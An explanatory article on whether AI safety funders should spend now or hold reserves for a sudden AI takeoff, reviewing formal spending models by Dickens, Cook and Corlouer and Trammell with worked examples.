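# Spending AI safety money now or keeping reserves for a sudden AI takeoff

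## What are AI safety funders deciding when they spend or save?

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing catastrophic harm and to prepare society for their possible effects. Philanthropists fund a good part of it. *How to spend 100x more on safety*, a set of notes on the field's finances, estimates that the world spends $100 million to $500 million a year on AI safety, mostly through grants, compared with hundreds of billions on AI as a whole. Large donors have to choose how much to spend now and how much to keep. Many of them expect AI capabilities to leap at some point in the coming years, perhaps within months, but do not know when.

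A foundation that has $100 million for AI safety and expects no more can use each dollar in three ways. It can make grants for work today, which mostly means paying people. It can build a reserve, which is money that a funder deliberately holds back and invests to give later. Or it can spend the dollar today on preparing to give well later.

That last use is the least familiar. Ajeya Cotra, who in 2024 led technical AI safety grantmaking at Open Philanthropy, a large funder now called Coefficient Giving, described it in an interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours. She wanted the organisation to keep testing how much of its grantees' work AI could already do, so that it would notice when to start paying for AI on a large scale. She also thought it might need a new way to approve grants. A fairly junior employee usually brings a proposal to a manager, who argues for it through as many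 as four layers of approval, and she doubted that anyone would trust this process with a billion-dollar decision. This preparation is of little use to a foundation that has no money left when the time comes, so a funder who pays for it is also committing to keep some money in reserve.

### Takeoff and crunch time

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Some people expect it to take decades. A sudden takeoff lasts months or less, or begins with a jump few expected. The mechanism most people have in mind is an intelligence explosion, meaning very fast AI progress caused by AI systems doing research that produces better AI systems, which then do better research. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of very capable AI, argues that software improvements alone could plausibly keep this loop going even if the stock of computer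 chips stopped growing.

The effects would reach well beyond the AI industry. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI that can replace human researchers would probably produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years. To illustrate the pace, they imagine the twentieth century happening ten times faster. The Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum.

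AI already does a fair amount of AI research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents succeeded in October at 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, examined internal data at Anthropic and found that the company was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year before, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Outsiders cannot easily check that finding, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

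Crunch time is the short window in which AI is automating AI research and human choices can still change the outcome. Some writers use the phrase more narrowly, as in *Slowing AI*, where it means the period shortly before developers deploy the critical models. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that the default path might run about 12 months from the automation of AI research to a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any person) that nobody can control. After METR's report she went further, writing in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. She now works at METR, but she had no part in the report and did not see the unredacted version.

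Crunch time appeals to funders because money might then buy a new kind of work. When Cotra gave the interview, over 80% of her organisation's grant money went to salaries. She thought that in a few years most of it might go to AI labour, meaning research or other work that AI systems do and the funder pays for as computing time. She was receptive when the host suggested that the best plan might be to have billions of dollars ready for that moment and pay them out very fast.

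### Dividing money between years

Each further dollar a funder spends in a year tends to do a little less good than the one before, because a sensible funder pays for the best projects first. Economists call the good done by the next dollar its marginal value. A funder dividing money between this year and next should move it to the year where marginal value is higher, until it is equal in both.

Saving changes the comparison in two respects. A dollar held back grows, so next year the funder has more than a dollar. It may also come too late: AI may have caused a catastrophe by then, the decisions that mattered may be over, or the investments may have collapsed. With both in the sum, the best split is the one at which

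v₁ = p × (1 + r) × v₂

Here v₁ is the good done by the last dollar spent this year, v₂ is the good done by the last dollar spent next year if money can still help then, r is the return on the investment, and p is the chance that money can still help next year.

Suppose the foundation with $100 million has only two years to think about. Its good works in each year grow with the square root of its spending, so four times the money does twice the good. Its investments return 25%, and it sees an 80% chance that money will still help in year two. Since 0.8 × 1.25 is exactly 1, growth just makes up for the risk, and the last dollars match when the foundation spends the same sum in each year. It should spend $55.6 million now and let the other $44.4 million grow to $55.6 million. The split changes with the foundation's beliefs:

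| Belief about year two | Spend in year one | Spend in year two, if money still helps |
|---|---|---|
| 25% return, 80% chance that money helps, projects as good as today's | $55.6m | $55.6m |
| Same, but the reserve doubles (100% return) | $43.9m | $112.3m |
| Same as the first row, but each project does twice as much good | $23.8m | $95.2m |
| Same as the first row, but each project does half as much good | $83.3m | $20.8m |

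In this example, a much better investment return changes the best split between spending and saving by about $12 million, while a twofold change in the quality of later projects changes it by around $30 million in either direction. If the benefit of extra spending falls off faster, so that every doubling of a year's budget adds the same amount of good, the investment return no longer affects the split. A higher return lets the reserve fund more projects, but the extra money goes to less valuable ones, and the two effects cancel. Expecting AI investments to soar is therefore not enough reason on its own for a donor to save.

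The same arithmetic applies to spending on preparation. The foundation might spend $5 million of its $100 million on grant staff and procedures that do no good in year one. In the first case above, the foundation breaks even if that spending makes every dollar in year two about 6% more effective.

Funders don't know what year takeoff will happen. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) suggests estimating, for each possible date, how probable it is and how much good resources could do if it turned out to be right. People who are sure that AI will arrive soon often focus on the first estimate and take the second for granted. Several researchers have built formal models that compute what share of capital to spend each year. These models generally recommend faster spending when AI is near, as does the toy model in *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working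 on AI safety?*

### From patient philanthropy to the AI version

Donors were debating whether to give now or later well before the debate turned to AI. The economist Philip Trammell argued for what is now called patient philanthropy, or investing money to give at a better moment in the distant future. In 80,000 Hours' *Phil Trammell on how becoming a 'patient philanthropist' might allow you to do far more good*, $1,000 growing at 5% a year becomes $17 million after two centuries. Growth alone doesn't justify waiting, because the cost of doing good may rise too. *RPTP Is a Strong Reason to Consider Giving Later* (RPTP is the rate of pure time preference, or how much less people value welfare merely because it comes later) answers that investors are impatient. If they demand 7% a year and 2% of that reflects impatience, the cost of a unit of welfare rises by only 5%, so a donor without that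 impatience does 2% more good by waiting a year. Trammell (2020), in *Discounting for patient philanthropists*, concluded that on standard assumptions such donors should invest most of their resources in most circumstances. Bouchard (2025), in *Two arguments against patient philanthropy*, objects that poor people could receive the money today and invest it in an index fund themselves at the same 7%. The present may also be unusually important, a concern Trammell addressed in a talk, *Philanthropy timing and the hinge of history*, where the "hinge" is a time whose high-impact opportunities will soon vanish. The AI version of the debate places that hinge a few years ahead and asks whether to save for it. It is uncertain whether the older argument carries over, because, as *A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy* concedes, there is no simple model or empirical finding for how the cost of reducing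 existential risk changes over time.

### Whose money it is

A large foundation gives enough to fund all the best projects within a year, so it has a strong reason to spread its spending over time. It also has to find people to assess the grants and do the work. Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, the summary of a podcast conversation between Will MacAskill and his colleague Tom Davidson, cites difficulty hiring as a main reason organisations are hard to expand today.

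For a founder or employee who owns shares in an AI company, saving means not selling, so the reserve rises and falls with the industry whose risks they want to reduce. They may also change their minds about giving at all, which Forethought calls value drift. One remedy MacAskill and Davidson discuss is giving the money irrevocably to an independent foundation with a binding constitution. Anthropic is preparing to list its shares on the stock market, and its shareholders' wealth may be large enough to change what every other donor should do.

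A pooled fund combines many people's gifts under one set of managers. Donors largely decide when their money will be spent by choosing a fund, because some funds are set up to pay out quickly and others to hold money for later. The Patient Philanthropy Fund at the charity Founders Pledge is for donors who want to wait.

Small donors give too little to use up the best projects, so their last dollar does about as much good as their first. The rule of equal marginal value therefore gives them no reason to spread their giving over time, and they should give everything in whichever year it does the most good per dollar after growth and risk. MacAskill and Davidson hold that the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors. Trammell (2021), in *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, seems to point the other way. It finds that patient funders among less patient ones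 often invest everything for long stretches, and that their relative gain can grow without limit as their share of the money shrinks. The disagreement probably comes from different assumptions about other donors. Trammell's impatient funders spend early and leave the later years to the patient one, whereas in AI safety many new donors may arrive in the later years.

### The pull in each direction

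Small donors have publicly debated whether to give now or save. In *Do short AI timelines demand short Giving timelines?*, ScienceMon (2025) reasoned that if superintelligence comes soon and goes horribly, the donor will not be around to help anyone in 2040, and that if it goes wonderfully, few people will need much help. ScienceMon concluded that both outcomes favour giving now, in this case to global health. Caleb Maresca replied that AI might displace almost all human labour and make people's wealth depend on what they already owned. A donor who had saved would then have more to give while billions of people were out of work. Tristan Cook guessed that capital would probably be useless, because he thought human disempowerment or extinction was the most likely result.

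Another participant, Jackson Wagner, divided the future into three periods. Today much of the work is neglected, but it is hard to tell what matters. During the transition, the future is still open, donors have more money and the priorities are clearer, but everyone else has noticed them too. After the transition, money may no longer matter. Wagner thought it made most sense to spend while the future can still be changed, which rules out the third period but doesn't settle the choice between the first two.

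People disagree in the same way about larger sums. In a draft he shared with a few people, MacAskill estimated that a large donor might give away 5% of their current philanthropic budget before the end of 2029. *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, from the charitable funding platform Manifund, puts the share at 30–50%. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz criticizes saving more harshly in remarks included in the forum copy of *Contra MacAskill*. He expects that by the time a saver gives, humanity will either have lost or be winning, with abundant funding and the highest-leverage opportunities gone.

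His two outcomes omit the situation a reserve is meant for, a crunch time when the result is still open and money is still scarce. Those who favour saving must believe that this window will exist, that they will recognise it, and that they will be able to buy AI labour when it opens. Cotra granted that her plan would fail if AI went from general ability to superintelligence in days or weeks, and that probably nobody would notice in time. The case for spending now depends on today's projects being able to use the money well, and on the results still mattering after the technology has changed. MacAskill's doubt about waiting is that giving money away well on a large scale may depend on lessons people can only learn one after another in the real world, which AI labour could not speed up.

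## How fast do the formal models say to spend?

Across three formal models of AI safety funding, the recommended spending rate for donors ranges from 0% to 35% of capital a year. Different assumptions about when AI will arrive explain part of this range, but different assumptions about how donors can use leftover money and how fast savings grow explain more of it.

### Money for the world after AI

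Dickens (2021), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?*, treated all the donors who support AI safety research as one fund. Once a decade, the fund decides how much to spend on research and invests the rest. Eventually, someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can do. If the fund has paid for enough research by then, the AGI is friendly and the fund can spend its remaining money on doing good. If it hasn't, everyone dies. Nobody knows when AGI will arrive or how much research is enough, so Dickens gave each a log-normal distribution, a lopsided curve with a long right tail. Under this distribution, a value more than twice the median is as likely as one less than half the median.

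The fund chooses its spending to make the following quantity, added up over all decades t, as large as possible:

P(AGI arrives in decade t) × P(research is sufficient by then) × ln(money left)

The logarithm means that each doubling of the leftover money adds the same welfare. The user supplies the starting capital, the investment return, and a median and spread for both the date and the research needed. The plan covers two centuries and sets spending by decade, because Dickens's software could not handle a separate decision for every year.

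| Median date of AGI | Best spending rate |
|---|---|
| 10 years away | 5% a year in the first decade, then 1–2% if AGI has not arrived |
| 2050 | A peak of about 3% a year in the decades around the median, then less |
| 100 years away | Nothing for 50 years, then about 1% a year |

Even with AGI a decade away, the best rate stays at or below 5% a year. Much of this is due to the last term in the objective, which gives the fund a reason unrelated to safety to hold money. In an earlier draft, Dickens gave leftover money no value and only minimised the chance of extinction. The best plan in that version was to spend a much larger share each decade, and under some conditions to spend everything at a certain point. He worried that this setup made the question trivial. One reader replied that donors could divide their money into a pot for AI safety and a pot for everything else, and spend each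 at its own rate. That seems right for a foundation with a fixed AI safety budget, and would bring the higher rates back.

The logarithm also makes the result depend on an arbitrary choice of unit. Extinction counts as zero welfare, but the logarithm of a sum of money depends on whether it is counted in dollars or in millions. Suppose a fund with $1 billion is considering spending half. Counted in millions, the logarithm of the whole fund is 6.9 and spending half lowers it by 0.7, so the fund should spend the money only if doing so makes survival at least 11% more likely, for example by raising its probability from 50% to 55.6%. Counted in dollars, the logarithm is 20.7, and a rise from 50% to 51.7% is enough. Dickens's write-up doesn't specify the unit, so the 3% and 5% are less informative than they seem.

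He also assumed that money turns into research instantly and at any scale, which he called unrealistic. When a reader asked whether the model would work for people as well as money, he reran it, supposing that the field had 1% of the labour it needed, that training new people returned 20% a year, and that the median date for AGI was 2050. The best plan was to only train people until 2050, then put about 30% of the available labour into research each decade. He later changed the program to allow for researchers who work this year also being able to work next year, and still got three decades of training alone. He wasn't sure that he had modelled this correctly. A plan that does no research before the median date also gives up on the half of futures in which AGI arrives earlier, which is hard to accept.

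### Research, influence and a fire alarm

Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, gave leftover money no value at all. Their single funder wants only to maximise the probability that AGI goes well. It can buy research, which includes knowledge, trained researchers and safe models, or influence over the people who develop AGI. With x for yearly spending on research, y for yearly spending on influence, and their best guesses filled in, the stocks of money (M), research (R) and influence (I) change each year as follows:

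M′ = rM − x − y

R′ = x^0.3 − 0.03R

I′ = c(t) × I^0.3 × y^0.2 − 0.25I

The small exponents on x and y stand for diminishing returns. Doubling the research budget yields 23% more new research, and doubling the influence budget yields 15% more new influence. Influence loses half its value in under three years, because developers fall behind or new ones appear, while research loses only 3% a year. The factor c(t) stands for competition, which reduces how much influence a dollar buys. By their guess, a dollar bought 60% as much in 2022 as in 2015, and would eventually buy 2% as much.

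Research and influence combine into a single number for preparedness, S, in which research has a weight of 0.6 and a lot of one makes up only partly for a lack of the other. The chance of success if AGI arrives in a given year is an S-shaped function of that number:

Q = 1 / (1 + e^(−l(S − S₀)))

Extra preparedness helps little when S is very low or very high, and a lot in between. The constants l and S₀ set how steep the curve is and where its middle lies. For each year, the funder multiplies Q by the probability that AGI arrives that year and discounts the result by 2% a year for other catastrophes. The funder then looks for the spending schedule with the highest total across all years.

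The method for finding it comes from optimal control theory, the mathematics of choosing a path over time. It puts a value on one more dollar, one more unit of research and one more unit of influence at every moment. On the best path, the last dollar spent on research adds as much as a dollar saved:

v_R × 0.3 × x^(−0.7) = v_M

Here v_R is the value of a unit of research and v_M the value of a saved dollar. An equation of the same form holds for influence. Both equations apply the earlier rule of equal marginal value at every moment instead of to two years. The authors solved the equations numerically and warned that their method may find a good schedule that is not the best one.

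The table shows their average recommended spending for 2022–2030 as a share of capital. The figure in brackets is how much better the whole schedule does than spending a constant 4% a year.

| Making AGI go well is | Median AGI 2030 | Median AGI 2040 | Median AGI 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% (37.6% better) | 18% (18.4%) | 15% (11.8%) |
| Medium | 30% (39.3%) | 12% (14.9%) | 10% (12.0%) |
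| Hard | 35% (12.3%) | 8% (5.85%) | 5% (1.55%) |

They estimated that funders were then spending at most 3%, which is lower than every percentage in the table. For example, they assumed that at least a sixth of Open Philanthropy's $17.8 billion was meant for AI, and it had spent $80 million on AI risk in 2021. Their percentages are rough, and they give the last cell as 5% in one place and 6.5% in another.

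The bottom row has both the highest and the lowest rate in the table, probably because of the shape of the success curve. When the problem is hard, the funder starts on the flat part of the curve and needs a lot of preparedness before extra money does much good. It can let its savings grow first if it has decades, but not if it has only eight years. Changing the starting sum has a similar effect, since a funder with a tenth of the money saves in order to reach the steep part later, while a funder with ten times as much spends to reach it right away. Ten times the money roughly doubles the total the funder is maximising, from 0.32 to 0.67, and a tenth of the money cuts it to 0.09.

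According to the paper's summary, following the best schedule would improve the chance of success by 15% to 50% over a projection of the community's spending, but another copy gives 5% to 35%. Six of the nine figures in the table are below 15%, so the lower range fits better. The best schedule was also generally 5% to 15% better than spending only each year's investment growth, which keeps the capital constant. These are relative increases in the chance of success, not percentage points. They are worth having, but a funder could gain as much by picking better projects.

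All of these figures depend on what the authors believed in October 2022. They took $4 billion as the money committed to AI safety, about 15% of an estimated $32.3 billion in the effective altruism community, which provided most of this funding. More than half of the $32.3 billion was the fortune of Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed the following month. They assumed that capital would grow 20% a year at first and 8.5% in the long run, partly because new donors had been joining. At 20% growth, a funder who spends 12% of its capital still ends the year with about 5% more, so the reserve could keep growing even if funders spent faster, as the authors recommended. Cook noted that he had thought about each input for at least five minutes, and sometimes for only five.

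He later varied nearly all the inputs at random and looked for spending rates that did well across the resulting worlds. The best constant rate was 4% to 6% a year. When he allowed the rate to change in 2030, the best rates were about 8% before then and about 6% afterwards. He warned that he had used few samples. Even so, these rates are much lower than most in the table, and a funder who doubts its own inputs has reason to prefer them.

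The fire alarm is the part of the model closest to a reserve for crunch time. When it sounds, the funder learns exactly how far away AGI is and can spend part of its remaining money on last-minute work. Compared with no alarm, a six-month alarm with 10% of capital spent during it raised the total by 36%, and a one-year alarm with 20% spent raised it by 56%. Surprisingly, the prospect of an alarm also increased the optimal spending beforehand, and the authors guessed that it works like having more money at the start. The headline results don't include the alarm.

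### What the critics found

Philip Trammell, the economist behind patient philanthropy, skimmed the paper and posted several pages of comments. He thought the approach was largely on the right track for someone who controls the whole AI safety budget, but that the paper contained mistakes large enough to make its numbers unreliable. For example, it seemed to him that the value of spending after the alarm relative to spending before it depended on the unit of money.

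Whether a lower exponent makes spending less productive depends on the unit of money. The model lowers the exponent on research spending from 0.3 before the alarm to 0.05 after it, to represent the expectation that money would buy little research in a panic. Suppose a funder spends $800 million a year. If money is measured in millions, annual research output falls from 800^0.3 = 7.4 units before the alarm to 800^0.05 = 1.4 after it, a drop of about 80%. If money is measured in billions, output rises slightly, from 0.8^0.3 = 0.94 units to 0.8^0.05 = 0.99.

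Cook replied that the main results assume no spending after the alarm. He had also measured money in millions and started with thousands of them, so the smaller exponent lowered returns, as he intended. He proposed that a future version keep the same exponent throughout and multiply returns by a constant after the alarm, which would remove the dependence on units. In a later forum comment he called the original version "subtly problematic" and said he hadn't computed corrected results. The 36% and 56% gains from the alarm therefore deserve little weight.

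It is also unclear whether the alarm raises or lowers spending beforehand. In the sensitivity test, it raises spending. But according to the notes on the random-input version, spending is expected to be faster without the alarm. Cook also wrote in his replies that the spending rates in the main results are probably too high if there will be many good opportunities after an alarm. Someone who favours a reserve would expect that result.

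Another commenter objected to a second model in the paper's appendix. In this model, the funder has a stock of things that grow, such as skills, people and trust, and can "crunch" them, which means converting them into work that helps immediately but soon becomes outdated. With a median AGI date of 2030, the funder does best to crunch 5% to 10% of the stock a year, and with later medians up to about 3%. In every case, crunching peaks after the single most likely date for AGI. The commenter found this timing so counterintuitive that they thought it might count against the whole model.

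The authors explain that waiting is better as long as the stock grows faster than the probability of AGI falls. This explanation holds up better than the commenter suspected, because a log-normal curve peaks long before its median. If the curve starts in 2022 and gives a 50% chance of AGI by 2030 and 75% by 2040, it peaks at about the end of 2023. In the 2040 case it peaks around 2027. Even at the median date of 2030, the yearly probability of AGI is falling by only about 12% a year, while the authors assumed that the stock grows by 20% to 40%. The early peak is an odd assumption, though, because in 2022 few people who expected AGI by 2030 can have thought 2023 was the most likely year.

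Other readers doubted that donors could spend 35% of their capital well. The model assumes an endless supply of projects, each a little worse than the one before. One reader suspected that funders were already paying for everything that looked worthwhile, and that funding much weaker projects could do harm by giving effective altruism a reputation for wasting money. The model leaves out this risk because it assumes that every extra dollar does some good.

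*How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* (Cook, 2022) uses the model to compare spending too slowly with spending too fast, a question these problems affect less. A funder who is almost certain of a medium timeline, then learns that the short one is right, gains 40% by changing its schedule. A funder who is almost certain of the short timeline, then learns that the medium one is right, gains 20%. By Cook's best guesses, then, spending too slowly is worse than spending too fast.

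### When donors disagree with each other

Trammell's broader objection was that the model assumes a single funder. Someone who controls only part of the money has to consider how the other funders will respond, which makes it a problem in game theory. Cook answered that he had first built the model for work on preventing vast future suffering caused by AI, which had more or less one large funder. He thought the simplification was good enough for AI safety in general, since the donors share a goal.

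Interaction between funders can greatly change when each one spends, as Trammell's 2021 paper on public goods shows. In its model, several funders pay for the same good, and each cares about total spending in every year, whoever provides it. They differ in patience, meaning how much they discount the future. A funder who controlled all the money would want total spending to grow over time, and a more patient one would want it to grow faster. Total spending can't grow at two rates at once, so a patient and an impatient funder spend in different years, with the patient one waiting until the other has run out of money.

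An example with two donors and two years shows how an impatient donor can change what a patient one should spend. Each donor has $50 million, savings earn nothing, and the good done each year is proportional to the square root of their combined spending that year. The patient donor values both years equally and wants $50 million spent in each. The impatient donor values next year's good half as much and wants $80 million spent this year and $20 million next year. If the patient donor ignores the other and spends $25 million each year, the impatient donor spends all $50 million now, because next year already has more than the $20 million it wants. Total spending is then $75 million this year and $25 million next year. If the patient donor instead saves everything for next year, the impatient donor still spends $50 million now, so $50 million is spent in each year, as the patient donor wanted.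 The patient donor should therefore spend nothing this year, even though it would spend half the money this year if it controlled all of it.

In this example, a patient donor with $20 million has no effect alongside an impatient one with $80 million. Whatever the small donor does, the large one adjusts its spending to bring the totals back to $80 million and $20 million. Over decades the patient donor does much better, because the others run down their funds while its own keeps growing.

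A donor who expects AGI in four years discounts the 2040s heavily, just as an impatient donor would. If such donors spend fast, those who expect AGI later have a reason to save for the years the others are neglecting. If other donors are going to give more later, that is a reason to give sooner. Peter McCluskey, commenting on Dickens's newer model, wrote that he expects other people's donations to rise as they become richer and more aware of AI, and that this strongly influences his own giving.

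### Equal amounts until an unknown date

Dickens returned to the question in *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines* (2026) for a personal reason. He had put much of his earnings from a technology startup into a donor-advised fund, which gives the donor an immediate tax deduction and lets the money go to charities later. Because he now earned very little, that fund might hold most of what he would ever give.

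His new model has no optimisation in it. He assumes that money stops mattering after the singularity, by which he means the moment when AI transforms everything. Early donations can have effects that compound, and late donations benefit from better information. As he isn't sure which matters more, he wants to give the same amount every year until the singularity. If it were five years away, he would give 20% of his starting sum each year, and if it were ten years away, 10%. If he thinks the two dates equally likely, he divides the money into two halves and uses one schedule for each:

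- Years one to five: half of 20% plus half of 10%, which is 15% a year.
- Years six to ten, if the singularity hasn't come: half of 10%, which is 5% a year.

The amounts add up to 5 × 15% + 5 × 5% = 100%. Extended to any set of dates, the rule gives this share of the starting sum in year T:

share(T) = sum, over every date t from T onwards, of P(singularity in year t) / t

The first-year share is therefore the average of 1/t. When the date is uncertain, this is higher than one divided by the average t, so uncertainty speeds up spending. In the example, the average date is 7.5 years away, which would mean spending 13.3% a year if that date were certain, but the rule gives 15% for the first year.

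Dickens then used two smooth distributions with a median of seven years. For both, the recommended spending is about 20% at first and falls after that. The log-normal result matches the average of 1/t, which is e^(σ²/2) divided by the median, where σ measures the spread. With σ = 0.8, which puts 68% of the probability between about three and sixteen years, this average is just under 20%. The other distribution, a Pareto, has a fatter tail and rules out the singularity in the first three years. Its average of 1/t gives only 15% a year at first. That rises to about 18% if the distribution is cut off at 20 years and rescaled to 100%, so some of the recommended 20% may come from where Dickens ended the simulation.

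He advises recalculating before each donation, because the passing of time is information. In the two-date example, however, the donor learns nothing during the first four years, since neither date has come. A donor who recalculates every year anyway gives 15%, 15.3%, 16%, 17.3% and 21.3% of the original sum, and has 15% left after five years instead of 25%. Each recalculation divides the remaining money evenly between the two schedules again, although the five-year half has shrunk faster, which moves money from the distant date to the near one. The donor should therefore keep to the original plan until something new happens.

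How far is the rule from a calculated optimum? With the same two dates and no investment return, a donor can choose the amounts that do the most expected good:

| | Years 1–5 | Years 6–10 |
|---|---|---|
| Dickens's rule | 15% a year | 5% a year |
| Best split if good grows with the square root of spending | 16% | 4% |
| Best split if each doubling of a year's budget adds the same good | 13.3% | 6.7% |

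His shortcut gives a result between the two, which is reassuring for a donor who accepts his other assumptions. Readers questioned the missing investment return. OscarD called it "pretty key" and thought that 50–100% a year was reasonable for funds that bet on AI. Dickens answered that he generally assumes 5%, which would barely change the results. Both are right about the arithmetic. In the square-root case, a 5% return lowers the first year's spending from 16% to 13.7% of the starting sum, and a 50% return lowers it to 2.6%. In the other case the return cancels out, as it did for the foundation with $100 million. So how much to save depends on an investment forecast and on how quickly good projects run out, neither of which the model includes.

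### Why the answers differ

The models' recommended spending rates differ even when their AI timelines are similar. The table compares the rates for median AI arrival times of seven to ten years.

| Model | Median arrival | Early spending | Growth of savings | Use of money after AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dickens, 2021 | 10 years | 5% of capital a year | Chosen by the user | Valuable, with diminishing returns |
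| Cook and Corlouer | 8 years | 25–35% of capital a year | 20% a year, falling towards 8.5% | None |
| Dickens, 2026 | 7 years | About 20% of the starting sum a year | None | None |

The largest gap, between the 5% spending rate and the others, mostly reflects whether money is still useful after AGI. Donors who want to use their fortunes in the world after AGI should save much more than donors who care only about reaching it safely. Large foundations often want both, so for them choosing between the models means deciding how to divide their money among causes.

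The gap between 20% and 25–35% is smaller than it looks because Dickens's 20% is a share of the original sum, while Cook and Corlouer's percentages are shares of the capital available each year, including growth. A donor who kept spending at Dickens's rate would run out of money in five years. Someone who spends 30% a year of a fund that grows 20% a year still has 42% of the starting amount after five years. The funder in Cook and Corlouer's model also has to replace influence that fades and faces rising prices for it. Dickens left out both of these reasons to buy early.

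All three models have AGI arriving at a single point in time. Dickens's two models have no warning and no crunch time, so a reserve can't help during the takeoff. He listed a slow takeoff among the extensions he decided weren't worth the added complexity. Cook and Corlouer's model includes a crunch time if the user switches on the fire alarm, and they guess that it lasts six months. They suggest that anyone who expects a slow takeoff with very capable AI tools should use the alarm and set the returns to research high. Their own setting was low, because they thought a few researchers inside one laboratory would be doing the work that mattered and outside money would hardly affect how much they got done. If Ajeya Cotra is right that funders will be able to buy AI labour on a large scale, that setting is too pessimistic and the recommended 5% to 35% is probably too high. Nobody has published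 a corrected run showing by how much.

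## What does a sudden takeoff do to the value of a reserve?

The formal models mostly vary the date on which advanced AI arrives, which determines how long a reserve can grow and how much time today's projects have to mature. A funder who saves for crunch time also needs to estimate how long it will last and how much warning there will be. Someone who expects takeoff in 15 years could think it will take a month or several years. The length and the warning determine whether the funder can use the reserve at all.

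### A test with four factors

The rule for dividing money between two years had one term, p, for the chance that money can still help later. For a takeoff it helps to split p in two, because a reserve can fail in two ways. The window may never open or may pass unnoticed, and a funder who does notice may not get the money out in time. A dollar held in reserve then does more good than a dollar spent today if

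w × d × G × m > 1

- w is the chance that a window opens in which money can still act, and that the funder recognises it.
- d is the share of the reserve that the funder can spend before the window closes.
- G is the number of dollars that each reserved dollar has grown into.
- m is the good done by a dollar in the window, compared with a dollar today.

The numbers below are invented to show how the test behaves.

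| Case | w | d | G | m | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual takeoff | 0.8 | 0.8 | 3 | 0.7 | 1.34 |
| Sudden takeoff | 0.3 | 0.3 | 3 | 2 | 0.54 |
| Sudden, but money does ten times as much good as today | 0.3 | 0.3 | 3 | 10 | 2.70 |
| Sudden, but the funder has prepared to pay out faster | 0.3 | 0.6 | 3 | 2 | 1.08 |

If takeoff is gradual, a later dollar does less good than one spent today because other donors have had time to fund the best projects, but the reserve's growth more than makes up for this. If takeoff is sudden, a later dollar does twice as much good as one spent today, but the funder can expect to use only 9% of the reserve. For a funder who thinks the two cases are equally likely, a dollar saved does on average 0.94 times as much good as a dollar spent now, which slightly favours spending now. Saving is better if the chance of a sudden takeoff is below 43%.

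That average has to come from the two products. Averaging each factor first (0.55, 0.55, 3 and 1.35) and then multiplying gives 1.23, which reverses the answer. In these numbers, money matters most in the scenario with the least warning. This is easy to miss because "we'll probably have some warning, and money could matter a lot" sounds like one scenario.

The date of takeoff matters mainly through its effect on G. A threefold gain takes about five years at 25% a year. If a gradual takeoff came after two years, G would be 1.56 and the product would fall to 0.70. If a sudden one came after ten years, G would be 9.3 and the product would rise to 1.68. So holding a reserve can be worse than spending now if a gradual takeoff comes early, and better if a sudden one comes late. But 25% a year would be hard for any investment to sustain for ten years, and a late date also gives today's projects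 more time to produce results, which lowers m.

### What the two changes show

Raising m to 10 makes a sudden takeoff the scenario that most favors saving, even though the funder has only a 30% chance of a usable window and can spend only 30% of the money in it. Saving breaks even in that scenario when m is 3.7. Nobody has measured m for a takeoff, so someone inclined to save can always pick a number high enough to justify it. A funder who relies on a high m should be able to say what the money would buy and why nobody else would pay for it.

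Doubling d also raises the product above 1, and a funder has some control over d. Suppose a foundation with $100 million can pay out $10 million a month, but first needs three months to agree on a plan. It would spend $90 million in a 12-month window, $30 million in a six-month window, and nothing in a three-month window. If it agreed on the plan beforehand, it would spend $60 million in the six-month window, raising d from 0.3 to 0.6. If the gradual and sudden cases are equally likely, this raises the average from 0.94 to 1.21. The foundation could spend up to 17% of its reserve on preparation and still do at least as well as by spending everything today.

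### Why the answer is usually a split

For a large funder, the right reserve is the size at which the product falls to exactly 1 for the last dollar. Read literally, the test implies saving everything or nothing, but marginal value falls with spending, so m shrinks as the reserve grows.

Suppose again that good grows with the square root of spending, and let m be the ratio when the funder spends equal sums now and in the window. The best reserve is then 43% of the money in the gradual case, 24% in the sudden case and 34% at even odds. A funder whose test gives 0.94, or even 0.54, should still hold some money back. The share rises to 89% if m is 10, and it is 39% with the faster payout. These figures assume that d does not change with the size of the reserve. If monthly payments are capped, that assumption fails and the reserve should be smaller, because money beyond the cap would never be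 paid out.

### What the test leaves out

The test treats w as fixed, but money spent today can change it. For funders with $1 billion in reserve in the sudden case, a grant for monitoring AI companies that raised the chance of a recognised window from 0.30 to 0.33 would do as much good as $54 million of ordinary grants today (0.03 × 0.3 × 3 × 2 × $1 billion). Donors who save therefore have their own reason to pay now for work that makes a takeoff slower or easier to see.

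Like Cook and Corlouer's model, the test counts leftover money as worthless. It also ignores other funders' reserves. If many funders wait for the same window, each will find the best projects already taken, and m will be lower than any of them planned for. Finally, the test assumes a single decision, whereas a real funder can reconsider every few months and release some of the money early.

### How long might the window last?

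Ajeya Cotra's estimate of about 12 months is the most closely tied to a reserve. The notes 80,000 Hours published with her interview, recorded in October 2025, put it at "perhaps a year or less". She told 80,000 Hours that using AI to make AI safe needs a window of at least six months or a year, even if nobody slows development down, so her main forecast is close to the minimum her plan requires. She would like society to stretch the transition to ten or twenty years, but she didn't treat that as the default.

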